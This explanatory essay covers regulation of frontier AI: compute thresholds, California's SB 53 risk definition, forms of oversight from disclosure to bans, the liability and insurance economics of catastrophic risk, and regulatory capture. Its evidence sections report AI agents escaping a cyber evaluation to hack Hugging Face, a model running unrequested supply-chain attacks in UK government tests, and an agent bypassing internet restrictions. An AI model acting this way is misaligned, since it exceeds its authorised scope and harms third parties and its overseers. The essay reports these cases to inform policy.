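# Targeted oversight of highly capable AI: severe risks and the danger of regulatory failure

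## Severe risk, frontier models and the forms oversight can take

Oversight of highly capable AI means the rules and institutions that let people outside an AI company check, limit or stop what it does with its most powerful systems. Most of this law is new. *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), by the law firm Goodwin, describes California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, as the first American statute on the safety of such systems.

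Oversight of frontier models centres on who decides whether a company may release a model, and on what terms. Suppose a company's own tests suggest that its new model may help an attacker disable a power grid. The model is also very good at ordinary programming, and customers are waiting for it. The company's management, a state agency, a national government or the European Commission could make the decision, perhaps with advice from an outside auditor. External control means that a body the developer does not run has a binding say in the decision.

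### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. A general-purpose model can draft a contract, write code and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older systems did one job each.

Writers use the word "frontier" in different senses, which matters for the law. Toner and Fist, two policy researchers who ran workshops on regulating these models in 2023, distinguished two. In the first, the frontier is the moving edge of the field, and a model drops out of it when others overtake it. In the second, a frontier model is any model above a certain level of danger, however old. An early white paper by Anderljung and colleagues used the second sense, defining frontier models as those with possible capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A model that can help disable a power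 grid in 2026 will presumably still be able to do so in 2030, when much better models exist. A rule based on danger would still cover it then, but a rule that applied only to the most advanced models would not.

Toner and Fist nevertheless thought the moving edge more workable, because it directs governments' attention to the models whose abilities are least certain. (Microsoft and OpenAI staff gave their workshops technical help, and Toner sat on OpenAI's board at the time.) They left open what to do about specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. An advanced successor could be dangerous without being general-purpose.

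Legislators in California and New York have settled for a quantity they can count, training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, often many billions of them, until its outputs improve, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. Both states draw the line at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* sets out for New York. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips, working in parallel without any loss, would take about 116 days.

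Compute appeals to regulators for practical reasons. Toner and Fist observed that, for a given type of model, more compute goes with more capability. Compute is also fairly easy to measure, and a high threshold spares small firms, since the largest training runs of 2023 already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. But compute measures the effort put into training a model, so it indicates danger only as long as the two rise together. A fixed threshold that captures only frontier models in one year will also cover models well behind the frontier a few years later, so SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year from 2027.

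### What makes a risk severe

A severe risk is a risk of mass casualties, very large economic damage or loss of human control over an AI system. Statutes usually use the term "catastrophic risk" and need to define it exactly. California's SB 53, reproduced in the online archive of AI laws AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to either the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.

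The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

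The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software when the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

The power-grid model fits these terms badly. If the model plans and runs the attack by itself, the clause on cyberattacks covers it. If a human attacker directs the operation and the model only supplies code and advice, that clause seems not to apply, because a person is supervising, even if with bad intent. The clause on expert assistance does not apply either, since it covers only four kinds of weapon and malicious code is not one of them. On a plain reading, a blackout that kills hundreds of people could therefore fall outside California's definition because a human directed the attack. A court might read "meaningful human oversight" more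 generously. It would also have to decide how to count a city's lost trade, since the statute's billion-dollar threshold refers to property, tangible or intangible.

The casualty figure is also low enough that a bad industrial accident with fifty-one serious injuries counts as a severe risk, as do the deaths of millions that some of the people most worried about AI have in mind. An argument that succeeds for one may not succeed for the other.

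Four routes to such harm come up most often. A model with expert knowledge of biology could guide untrained people through making and spreading a pathogen, so many more people could start an epidemic. In a cyber attack, a model that finds and exploits software flaws could help shut down hospitals, payment systems or the electricity supply faster than defenders can repair them. Loss of control means that a system acting on its own gets past its developer's restrictions and does damage that nobody ordered or can quickly stop. Finally, automated AI research could produce new models faster than people can test them, so dangerous abilities could arrive before safeguards.

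The fourth risk, automated AI research, causes harm through the other three rather than directly. SB 53 does not list it, but the act requires large developers to assess the risks of using their models internally, which is where automated research would take place. Legislators have since begun to treat it as a separate subject, often under the name recursive self-improvement. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement.

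The likelihood of these risks remains in dispute. In 2023 Toner and Fist reported that experts disagreed widely about when, or even whether, they would materialise. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that rogue OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has warned that similar incidents are likely. The Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents there have been and what the companies changed afterwards. These events make cyber attack and loss of control harder to dismiss as speculation, but they are not evidence about biological weapons.

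### From voluntary promises to prohibition

The forms of oversight differ in how much control over the release decision they take away from the company. The lightest is a voluntary promise, where the company writes its own safety policy, judges whether the grid model complies, and can change the policy if it doesn't. California's legislature found in SB 53 that the major developers had already adopted such policies, but that not all developers were reporting consistently or fully enough to protect the public.

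Disclosure rules make some of what developers have promised legally binding. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish its safety framework and, by the time it releases a model, a summary of its risk assessment. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it does not need approval to release the model. An analysis by the California State Assembly called this a "very light-touch approach", much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. Toner and Fist had proposed a slightly stronger variant, a national registry in which a developer would have to enter a model before anyone could lawfully use, buy or sell it. The regulator would have collected information about the model, but the company would still have decided whether to release it.

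In an audit, an independent verifier from outside the company checks whether its safety claims are true. Illinois's law for frontier developers, SB 315, includes audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. California has so far regulated the auditors but left audits voluntary, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. If an auditor concludes that the safeguards on the grid model are weak, the company may still release the model unless another rule attaches a consequence to that finding.

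Under a licensing system, a company must obtain permission before it may train or release a model, and it may not proceed if the authority does not respond. In 2023 Toner and Fist judged licences for training premature. Several difficulties with the more demanding rules had come up in their workshops: there was no mature practice of risk management to write into a licence, agencies lacked people who understood the technology, and a heavy burden would push developers to build systems just outside the rules. The lack of expertise has eased somewhat at state level, now that New York has set up an office to oversee frontier developers. The incentive to build just outside the rules exists under any strict rule and does not go away with time.

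Blocking power, the authority to stop a model's training, internal use or release, or to withdraw it afterwards, does not require a licensing system. The European Union is the working example. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A developer there may proceed until the Commission intervenes. The Commission began with formal requests for information, the first of which Mätzler dates to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

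Prohibition is the heaviest form of oversight, but in practice it is often narrower than the word suggests. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine banned practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases. One of the newest bans covers systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent. According to the Irish law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the ban on selling such a system applies only if the images are its intended purpose or a foreseeable and reproducible result that the provider has not taken adequate measures to prevent. A similar ban for attacks on infrastructure would permit the grid model if its safeguards held. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill before Congress, is much wider. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities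 And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would bar the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to protect the public.

This order ranks the forms of oversight by who makes the decision, not by cost. A thorough audit may well cost a company more than a simple licence. The decision can differ between a model's capabilities. For example, a developer or regulator might release the grid model to everyone but restrict its most dangerous cyber skills to vetted defenders. Governments can also act earlier through compute controls, which are rules on who may buy, rent or use advanced AI chips in large quantities.

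### Whether, what and who

Arguments about AI regulation often conflate whether any external control is needed, what it should cover, and who should exercise it. A person can believe that external control is needed and still oppose almost every proposed bill.

Whether control is needed depends on the developers. A law adds only paperwork if they have both the means and a sufficient motive to prevent severe harm, but it may help a great deal if competition or ignorance leads them to release the grid model too early. The existence of statutes does not prove that control is needed, since legislators can be wrong.

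The scope of control is a separate question, and much of the hostility to "AI regulation" is about scope. Toner and Fist stressed that rules for frontier models would leave algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and job losses mostly untouched, because those harms do not come chiefly from the most advanced systems. The EU's AI Act deals with both kinds of harm, but its labels can mislead. Its "high-risk" category is about uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and the safety components of infrastructure. That category would cover software that helps run a power grid, while a model that might help someone attack the grid falls under the separate rules for general-purpose models. Objecting to the hiring rules therefore does not imply any view on severe risk.

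People who want more oversight of AI can disagree about how to divide it between the federal government and the states. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on a discussion in Washington on 1 December in which all three speakers wanted more oversight. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep matters such as fraud and children's safety. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, wanted a harmonised national approach. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections.

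The underlying issue in that dispute is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from placing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now proposes a federal "floor", which displaces only weaker state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Schruers and Butler could both support a national law and still disagree completely about its preemption clause.

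### The law in December 2026

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and states have acted first. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, under a Republican president, so the American proposals below may change within months. The European dates reflect the Digital Omnibus, the July 2026 regulation that amended the AI Act and postponed part of it (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026).

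| Status | Where | Measure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | California | SB 53, on disclosure and incident reports, since 1 January 2026 | Goodwin |
| In force | EU | AI Act duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines since August 2026 | Legal 500 |
| In force | EU | AI Act bans on certain practices, the newest since 2 December 2026 | William Fry |
| Enacted, not yet in force | New York | RAISE Act, on disclosure and incident reports, from 1 January 2027 | National Law Review |
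| Enacted, not yet in force | Illinois | SB 315, which adds independent audits, from the start of 2027 | The Paypers |
| Enacted, not yet in force | California | AB 1405, compulsory registration of AI auditors, from 1 January 2029 | Mondaq |
| Enacted, not yet in force | EU | AI Act duties for high-risk uses, from December 2027 and August 2028 | Legal 500 |
| Proposed | US Congress | FRONTIER Act: audits, incident reports and emergency orders against a model | Crowell & Moring |
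| Proposed | US Congress | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Crowell & Moring |
| Proposed | US Congress | AI Kill Switch Act: a duty to be able to shut systems down | Crowell & Moring |
| Proposed | EU | Public capacity to verify providers' own claims, which an open letter urges | Uuk |

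## The argument that developers cannot be left to control severe risks alone

The argument for external control predates all of these laws. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gave an early and full statement of it, calling self-regulation an important first step but unlikely to protect the public sufficiently. Most of the paper's 24 authors worked at universities, think tanks or law firms, but several worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the rules would bind.

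Their paper is mostly about why frontier models are hard to control. The reasons why a company might not try hard enough come largely from the economics of accidents, which is much older. Put together, the argument has five premises:

1. Some frontier models can contribute to severe harm.
2. A developer bears only part of that harm.
3. Competition punishes a company that holds back alone.
4. Payment after the event comes too late, or the developer cannot afford it.
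5. An outside body can reduce the risk.

The argument needs the first premise because otherwise there would be nothing to prevent, and the fifth because otherwise external control would have drawbacks and no benefits. The second and third each give sufficient reason to expect too little care from developers, so someone who thinks competition is harmless may still accept the conclusion because of the second. The fourth rules out the simpler remedy of letting companies do as they like and making them pay for the damage.

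### Some models can contribute to severe harm

This premise was a forecast in 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues wrote that current models did not yet appear to have such dangerous capabilities, but that regulators should prudently assume the next generation might. They feared four in particular: helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control through deception. California's definition of catastrophic risk does not list disinformation, so the other three matter here.

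The cyber forecast has held up best. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results for an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other organisations rely on) in 29.2% of runs. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the task. An earlier OpenAI model did the same in 6.3% of runs. The tests were simulated and OpenAI's cyber filters were switched off, so the results are better evidence of what the model can do than of what a customer could get it to do.

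AI agents have also broken into real systems. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July were supposed to stay inside a cyber evaluation. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes similar events at Anthropic. These cases only partly support the fear about human control, because Anthropic's own errors in setting up the tests were also a cause there.

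The evidence on biology is weaker. In a randomised trial published in February 2026, Hong and colleagues measured whether AI models helped 153 participants with laboratory work in biology, and found no significant uplift on the primary endpoint. The models dated from mid-2025, and a trial of that size can miss a moderate effect, so the result doesn't show that current models are harmless. But it is the best direct evidence available, and it does not support the premise. The chemical example in the 2023 paper also gives the premise little support. Researchers had used a drug-discovery system to look for highly toxic molecules and obtained more than 40,000 candidates, but that system was narrow, and Anderljung and colleagues had excluded narrow systems from their definition of a frontier model.

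The premise requires only one route to severe harm, and the cyber results make one plausible, although breaking into a company's servers is a long way from killing fifty people. Safeguards may be good enough. The blogger thezvi, who is far more worried about AI than most people, agrees in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that they solve most of the problems in practice for today's systems. But good safeguards do not show that companies need no supervision, because the dispute is about whether every company will build them, pay for them and keep them switched on.

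Anderljung and colleagues also predicted that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go undetected. A later article, Anderljung and Korinek's *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), gave the example of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model. Researchers had used it for nine months before anyone discovered that it solved problems better when told to think step by step. The 2026 break-ins support the prediction, since they surprised the companies that ran the tests. They also support the paper's claim that rules must apply before release, because the harm began during testing.

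The other prediction was that capabilities spread quickly. In 2023 the evidence was a handful of cases. For example, users posted Meta's LLaMa model online within a week of its restricted release, and a free copy of the protein-structure system AlphaFold 2 took two years to produce. The gaps between leading companies have stayed short. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American developers are usually at most a few months apart and at most a year ahead of Chinese models, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. He has a commercial interest in how people see that race, but his estimate fits the earlier pattern. If it is right, one careful company can keep a dangerous capability out of circulation for less than a year.

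### Developers bear only part of the harm

A company that causes an accident cannot lose more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. That person will treat the accident as if it cost $30,000, because that is the most a court can take. Economists call such a person judgment-proof. In the paper's other example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million could build a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage. The company may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

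The same arithmetic applies to much richer companies if the possible harm is large enough. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $3 billion would halve that chance. (These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the real probability.) The precaution would reduce the expected harm to society from $10 billion to $5 billion. But the company can lose only its own $1 trillion, so its expected loss would fall from $1 billion to $0.5 billion.

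That calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court would regard the precaution as reasonable care, a company that buys it owes nothing, and its expected loss falls from $1 billion to zero.

| $ billion | Society | Company, strict liability | Company, negligence |
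|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected loss with it | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Saving | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Cost of the precaution | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Net result | +2 | −2.5 | −2 |

A company that considers only its own finances will therefore refuse a precaution that would leave society $2 billion better off. A negligence rule reduces the problem, as Shavell showed in general, but does not remove it here. The company would have to be worth $6 trillion under strict liability, or $3 trillion under negligence, for the precaution to pay for itself.

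A good objection to this is that most disasters cost far less than $10 trillion, and the largest developers could pay for them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested the companies against a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could all pay easily. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not, and Trout was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, which did not fund the research.) The conclusion surprised him because he had earlier treated inability to pay as the industry's main problem. Anthropic has since raised $81 billion in its November 2026 stock-market flotation, as WPXI reported, about four times the sum in Trout's test.

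So the strength of the second premise depends on the size of the harm. The largest developers could pay in full for $1 billion of damage, the lower end of California's definition, so the judgment-proof problem gives no reason to regulate them for harms of that size. It does give a reason when the harm is a pandemic or a long power failure across a continent. This is a problem for statutes that use one definition to cover harms of both sizes.

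Companies also stand to lose future profits and their reputation. The $1 trillion in the example already includes the profits that investors expect, because it is a market value. Reputation is a weaker deterrent than one might hope because companies share it. Trout compares a major AI accident to Three Mile Island, the American nuclear accident of 1979 that damaged the whole industry. If the public blames every developer for one company's disaster, each has a reason to leave expensive precautions to the others. Owners and staff may also care about the victims, in which case the calculation understates how careful they will be.

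### Competition punishes a company that holds back

Even a developer that cares about the victims has rivals. Trout thinks the race between companies distorts their behaviour more than the limit on what they can pay. He does not expect that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash against accidents. Both men have spoken of advanced AI as a matter of human survival, and someone who believes that will not want a rival to develop it first.

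Companies in the race still pay to fix safety problems that lose them customers, such as chatbots that invent facts. Trout worries about rare disasters, where extra care attracts no customers and competitors can copy the safety research for free. He cites reports of hurried safety tests and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. This evidence is inconclusive, because the reports are selective and the survey measured what researchers want, not what companies spend.

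The companies' behaviour in 2026 is better evidence, though it is mixed. In February Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and removed a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. This shows how little a voluntary promise binds a company. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is close to a direct statement of the third premise, from a company that presents itself as unusually cautious.

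The companies then began to pause training anyway. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks in the same period, by its own account in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, OpenAI halted training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

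These pauses disprove the simplest version of the premise, that no company will ever slow down while its rivals continue. But the companies paused after break-ins or failed tests. A company that stops after its agents have attacked somebody has shown that it can react, but preventing a first disaster requires more than that. OpenAI's first pause also did not prevent the problems that led to its second.

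Anthropic's delay in November is a stronger counterexample because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced that the company would start training its next model at least six weeks late, in January instead of November, to improve security and alignment (the fit between a model's behaviour and human intentions). Six weeks would be about half of a three-month lead over the nearest rival. The company now also waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one, as Asianet Newsable reported. Smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

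Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that investors punish restraint. However, the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that a major index was adding the shares that day, so funds that track it had to buy them, which explains at least some of the rise. The post's more serious criticism is that nobody outside the company saw the original starting date or will see the real one, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to resume. The post does accept that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. The law on prospectuses therefore made the claim more believable than a promise alone would have.

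The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, was an attempt to get rivals to act together. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026), and it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. An agreement among competitors addresses the right problem, since a company that slows down together with its rivals does not fall behind them. But each signatory has to trust the others, and the only penalty for breaking the accord is embarrassment. In an earlier voluntary promise, also made in September, Anthropic and then OpenAI said they would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, but thezvi writes that they are letting evaluators in without giving them everything they promised, partly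 to protect trade secrets.

Amodei says that voluntary action will not be enough, and he has proposed federal legislation. His company would gain if the law held its rivals to rules it already follows, so his support proves little about whether the rules are good, though it is evidence of the pressure he is under. On the whole, the events of 2026 support a moderate version of the third premise. Companies will accept delays of weeks, sometimes longer, when they have been frightened or have some slack. None has shown that it would give up its competitive position, which a very dangerous model might require.

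### Liability and insurance as alternatives to regulation

If the problem is that developers do not pay for the harm they cause, the obvious remedy is to make them legally liable for it. Liability has two advantages. A court does not need to know in advance how to build a safe model, and a company that expects to pay for accidents will look for the cheapest way to prevent them.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four factors that decide between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the party at fault can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what the system costs to run. For frontier AI, these factors don't all favour the same approach. The companies know far more than any agency, which favours liability. Running costs also favour liability, because courts are needed only after an accident, while inspectors are needed all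 the time. Ability to pay favours regulation when the harm is very large, as the example showed.

The chance that a developer will escape liability probably favours regulation too. If a criminal uses a model to help make a pathogen, the victims may never learn which model it was, and the developer will argue that the criminal was to blame. Anderljung and Korinek thought that holding companies liable for reckless releases would probably require new legislation. This uncertainty weakens liability even when the company is rich. If the trillion-dollar developer expects victims to win only half the time, the precaution saves it $0.25 billion under strict liability instead of $0.5 billion.

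Shavell also modelled the two approaches together in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In that model, neither alone reduces risk to the right level, because regulators don't know enough about the risk and companies may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. The natural conclusion is to use both. Amodei also takes this position, in a passage that thezvi quotes and endorses. Amodei wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with every regulation.

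Insurance is supposed to solve the problem of payment, but it has to be compulsory because a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, seven-tenths of the premium would cover losses that the person with $30,000 would never have had to pay. For the trillion-dollar developer, the share is nine-tenths, so $9 billion of a fair $10 billion premium for full cover would pay for harm that otherwise falls on the victims.

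No insurer could offer that cover anyway. Trout puts the upper limit for commercial policies at about $20 billion, and all American property and casualty insurers together hold about $1.1 trillion in capital against unexpected losses. Adding a $20 billion policy to the developer's own assets would raise the sum at stake from $1 trillion to $1.02 trillion. The precaution would then be worth $510 million to the developer and its insurer, up from $500 million, so insurance hardly changes the financial incentive for harm on this scale. Insurance would matter much more for a small developer with few assets and a model that could do $10 billion of damage.

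Nuclear power is the usual precedent. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 made American reactor operators strictly liable and combined private insurance with public cover, with the federal government as a backstop. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) proposed something similar for frontier AI. The developer alone would be liable for a defined class of catastrophic events, whether or not it was at fault, up to a fixed cap and with compulsory insurance. He suggested that a cap much above, say, $200 billion would mainly lead companies to do less rather than take more care. But for a company worth $1 trillion, a cap at that level would make matters worse, because it would cut the most the company could lose by four-fifths and make the precaution worth only $0.1 billion to it. Trout's own principle, that the cap should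 be well above what a company can pay, implies a far higher figure for today's largest developers. It is also hard to decide what counts as an AI incident, and *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* expects disputes about it.

The better argument for insurance is that insurers inspect. Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers into the plants, and one insurer requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which the industry inspects itself. The institute once told a utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings that the company's two most senior executives had ignored, and both executives were dismissed as a result. For this to work with AI, insurers would have to see what a developer does. Shavell warned that insurance makes a company less careful if the insurer cannot tell, for example, how well the company trains its staff. In his 2025 paper, Trout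 recommends making insurance mandatory only for catastrophic risks, preferably through one specialised insurer that the developers own jointly.

This idea is promising, but it still relies on external control. A law that requires developers to buy insurance gives insurers binding power over them, because an insurer can refuse cover or insist on safer practices. The nuclear institute also worked under the constant threat of government action. Trout says that insurance cannot fully replace regulation. Neither damages nor insurance can help people who have already died, so their value for severe risks lies in making companies more careful beforehand. That effect is weakest for the largest disasters.

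### Whether an outside body can reduce the risk

Unlike a developer, an outside body loses no customers when it tells a company to wait. If it applies the same rule to every developer it can reach, none of them falls behind the others because of a six-week delay. Other dangerous industries already have this kind of oversight. Anderljung and Korinek noted that the Federal Aviation Administration must approve a new type of aircraft before it flies, and complained that building an apartment block involved more public oversight than building a frontier model. They wrote that it was unclear what the American government could have done in 2024 if it had learned that a company was about to release a dangerous model without adequate safeguards. That is still largely true at the federal level, since the bill that would allow emergency orders has not passed.

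It is much less certain that such a body would make good decisions. In the earlier example, the $3 billion precaution halved the risk. If it reduced the risk by only a quarter, it would save society $2.5 billion in expectation, and a regulator that ordered it would leave society $0.5 billion worse off. The precaution is worth its price only if it removes at least 30% of the risk. Nobody can measure a 0.1% chance of an unprecedented disaster, let alone how much one safeguard reduces it. Developers have the same difficulty, but they know their own systems better than a regulator does.

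Anderljung and Korinek answer that the regulator does not need more expertise than the company. The company would have to make the case that its model is safe, and the regulator would examine the evidence and decide how much risk is acceptable. This only works if the company presents its evidence honestly. thezvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that a determined company could not easily game. He says Anthropic has already written one safety document for California's law, separate from the policy it actually follows.

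METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn is more hopeful, because it shows that outsiders with enough access can learn things that matter for severe risk. Its researchers reviewed internal data, interviewed staff and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. They thought that help from AI explained much of the increase. But METR needed Anthropic's invitation to do this work, and it had no power to act on what it found.

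Rapid AI progress makes the regulator's task harder. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, and he worries that political institutions move too slowly to keep up. An agency that takes a year to examine a model may reach its decision after the company has replaced the model. Some protections, such as faster repair of software flaws and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, do not depend on the developer and would still help if a regulator failed or a foreign company ignored the regulator.

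The fifth premise is therefore the least certain. Aviation and nuclear power show that outside inspection can make a dangerous technology safer, but their regulators deal with machines that change slowly and accidents that engineers can study. Outside inspection of frontier AI has hardly any record yet, and even the European Commission began using its powers over these models only in August 2026.

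## Regulatory capture

An outside body makes AI safer only if it serves the public. Some regulators end up serving the companies they supervise, which economists call regulatory capture. Opponents of strict AI rules say the largest companies want them in order to keep rivals out, while supporters say the industry is using its influence to keep the law weak. Both claims could be true, of different companies or even of the same one, but each needs evidence.

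### What counts as capture

The modern theory comes from the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which then operates mainly for the industry's benefit. He listed four things an industry may want from the state: subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products, and price-fixing. Control over entry is often worth more than cash, because a cash subsidy attracts new firms that share it. His example was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers at least $5 billion a year. Half that sum in cash would have been worth as much to the industry if existing refiners had not had to share it with newcomers.

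Stigler looked for evidence in who gained from regulation. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, which were taking freight from the railways. Trucks competed best over short distances, so railways faced the most competition in states where their average haul was short. Across 48 states, Stigler found that the limit for four-wheel trucks was about 2,900 pounds higher for every extra 100 miles of average rail haul, after allowing for farm trucks and the quality of roads. Texas and Louisiana went further, letting a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

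The rule in Texas and Louisiana is hard to explain without the railways. The correlation is weaker evidence, and Stigler's general method was to infer the purpose of a law from its effects. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, reject that method. Every regulation makes somebody better off, so anyone who looks for a winner will find one. (Stigler's article never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out.)

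Carpenter and Moss define capture more strictly. It occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

1. an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
2. a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
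3. intent and action by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The first is often the hardest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking at the statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works well when an agency neglects its statute, but it helps less with AI, where most of the argument is about what the statute should say.

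Under this standard, lobbying is only an attempt at capture, since it may fail or may win a policy that also benefits the public. Sharing expertise is not capture either. An agency that asks a developer how the filters on the power-grid model work is relying on the industry, but it may have no better way to protect people. A rule can also benefit a firm without capture. A developer that already has a large testing team will benefit from compulsory tests even if it never spoke to legislators.

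Even a very suggestive document may not prove capture without evidence of what the regulator did. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that had created the federal railway commission. He wrote that the commission would satisfy the public's demand for supervision and would come to share the railways' view as it got older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss note that it contains only a prediction by an interested observer.

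Capture also comes in degrees. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, Moss and Carpenter call capture strong if B − K − C < η, where B is the regulation's benefits, K is its costs, C is the loss due to capture, and η is the minimum net benefit that makes the regulation worth having. Capture is weak if the regulation still meets that minimum. Suppose the minimum is zero and a testing rule brings benefits of $10 billion at a cost of $4 billion. If industry influence wastes $2 billion, the public is still $4 billion better off than with no rule, so the sensible response is to repair it. Repeal or complete replacement makes sense only if the loss exceeds $6 billion. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare.

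### Bootleggers and Baptists

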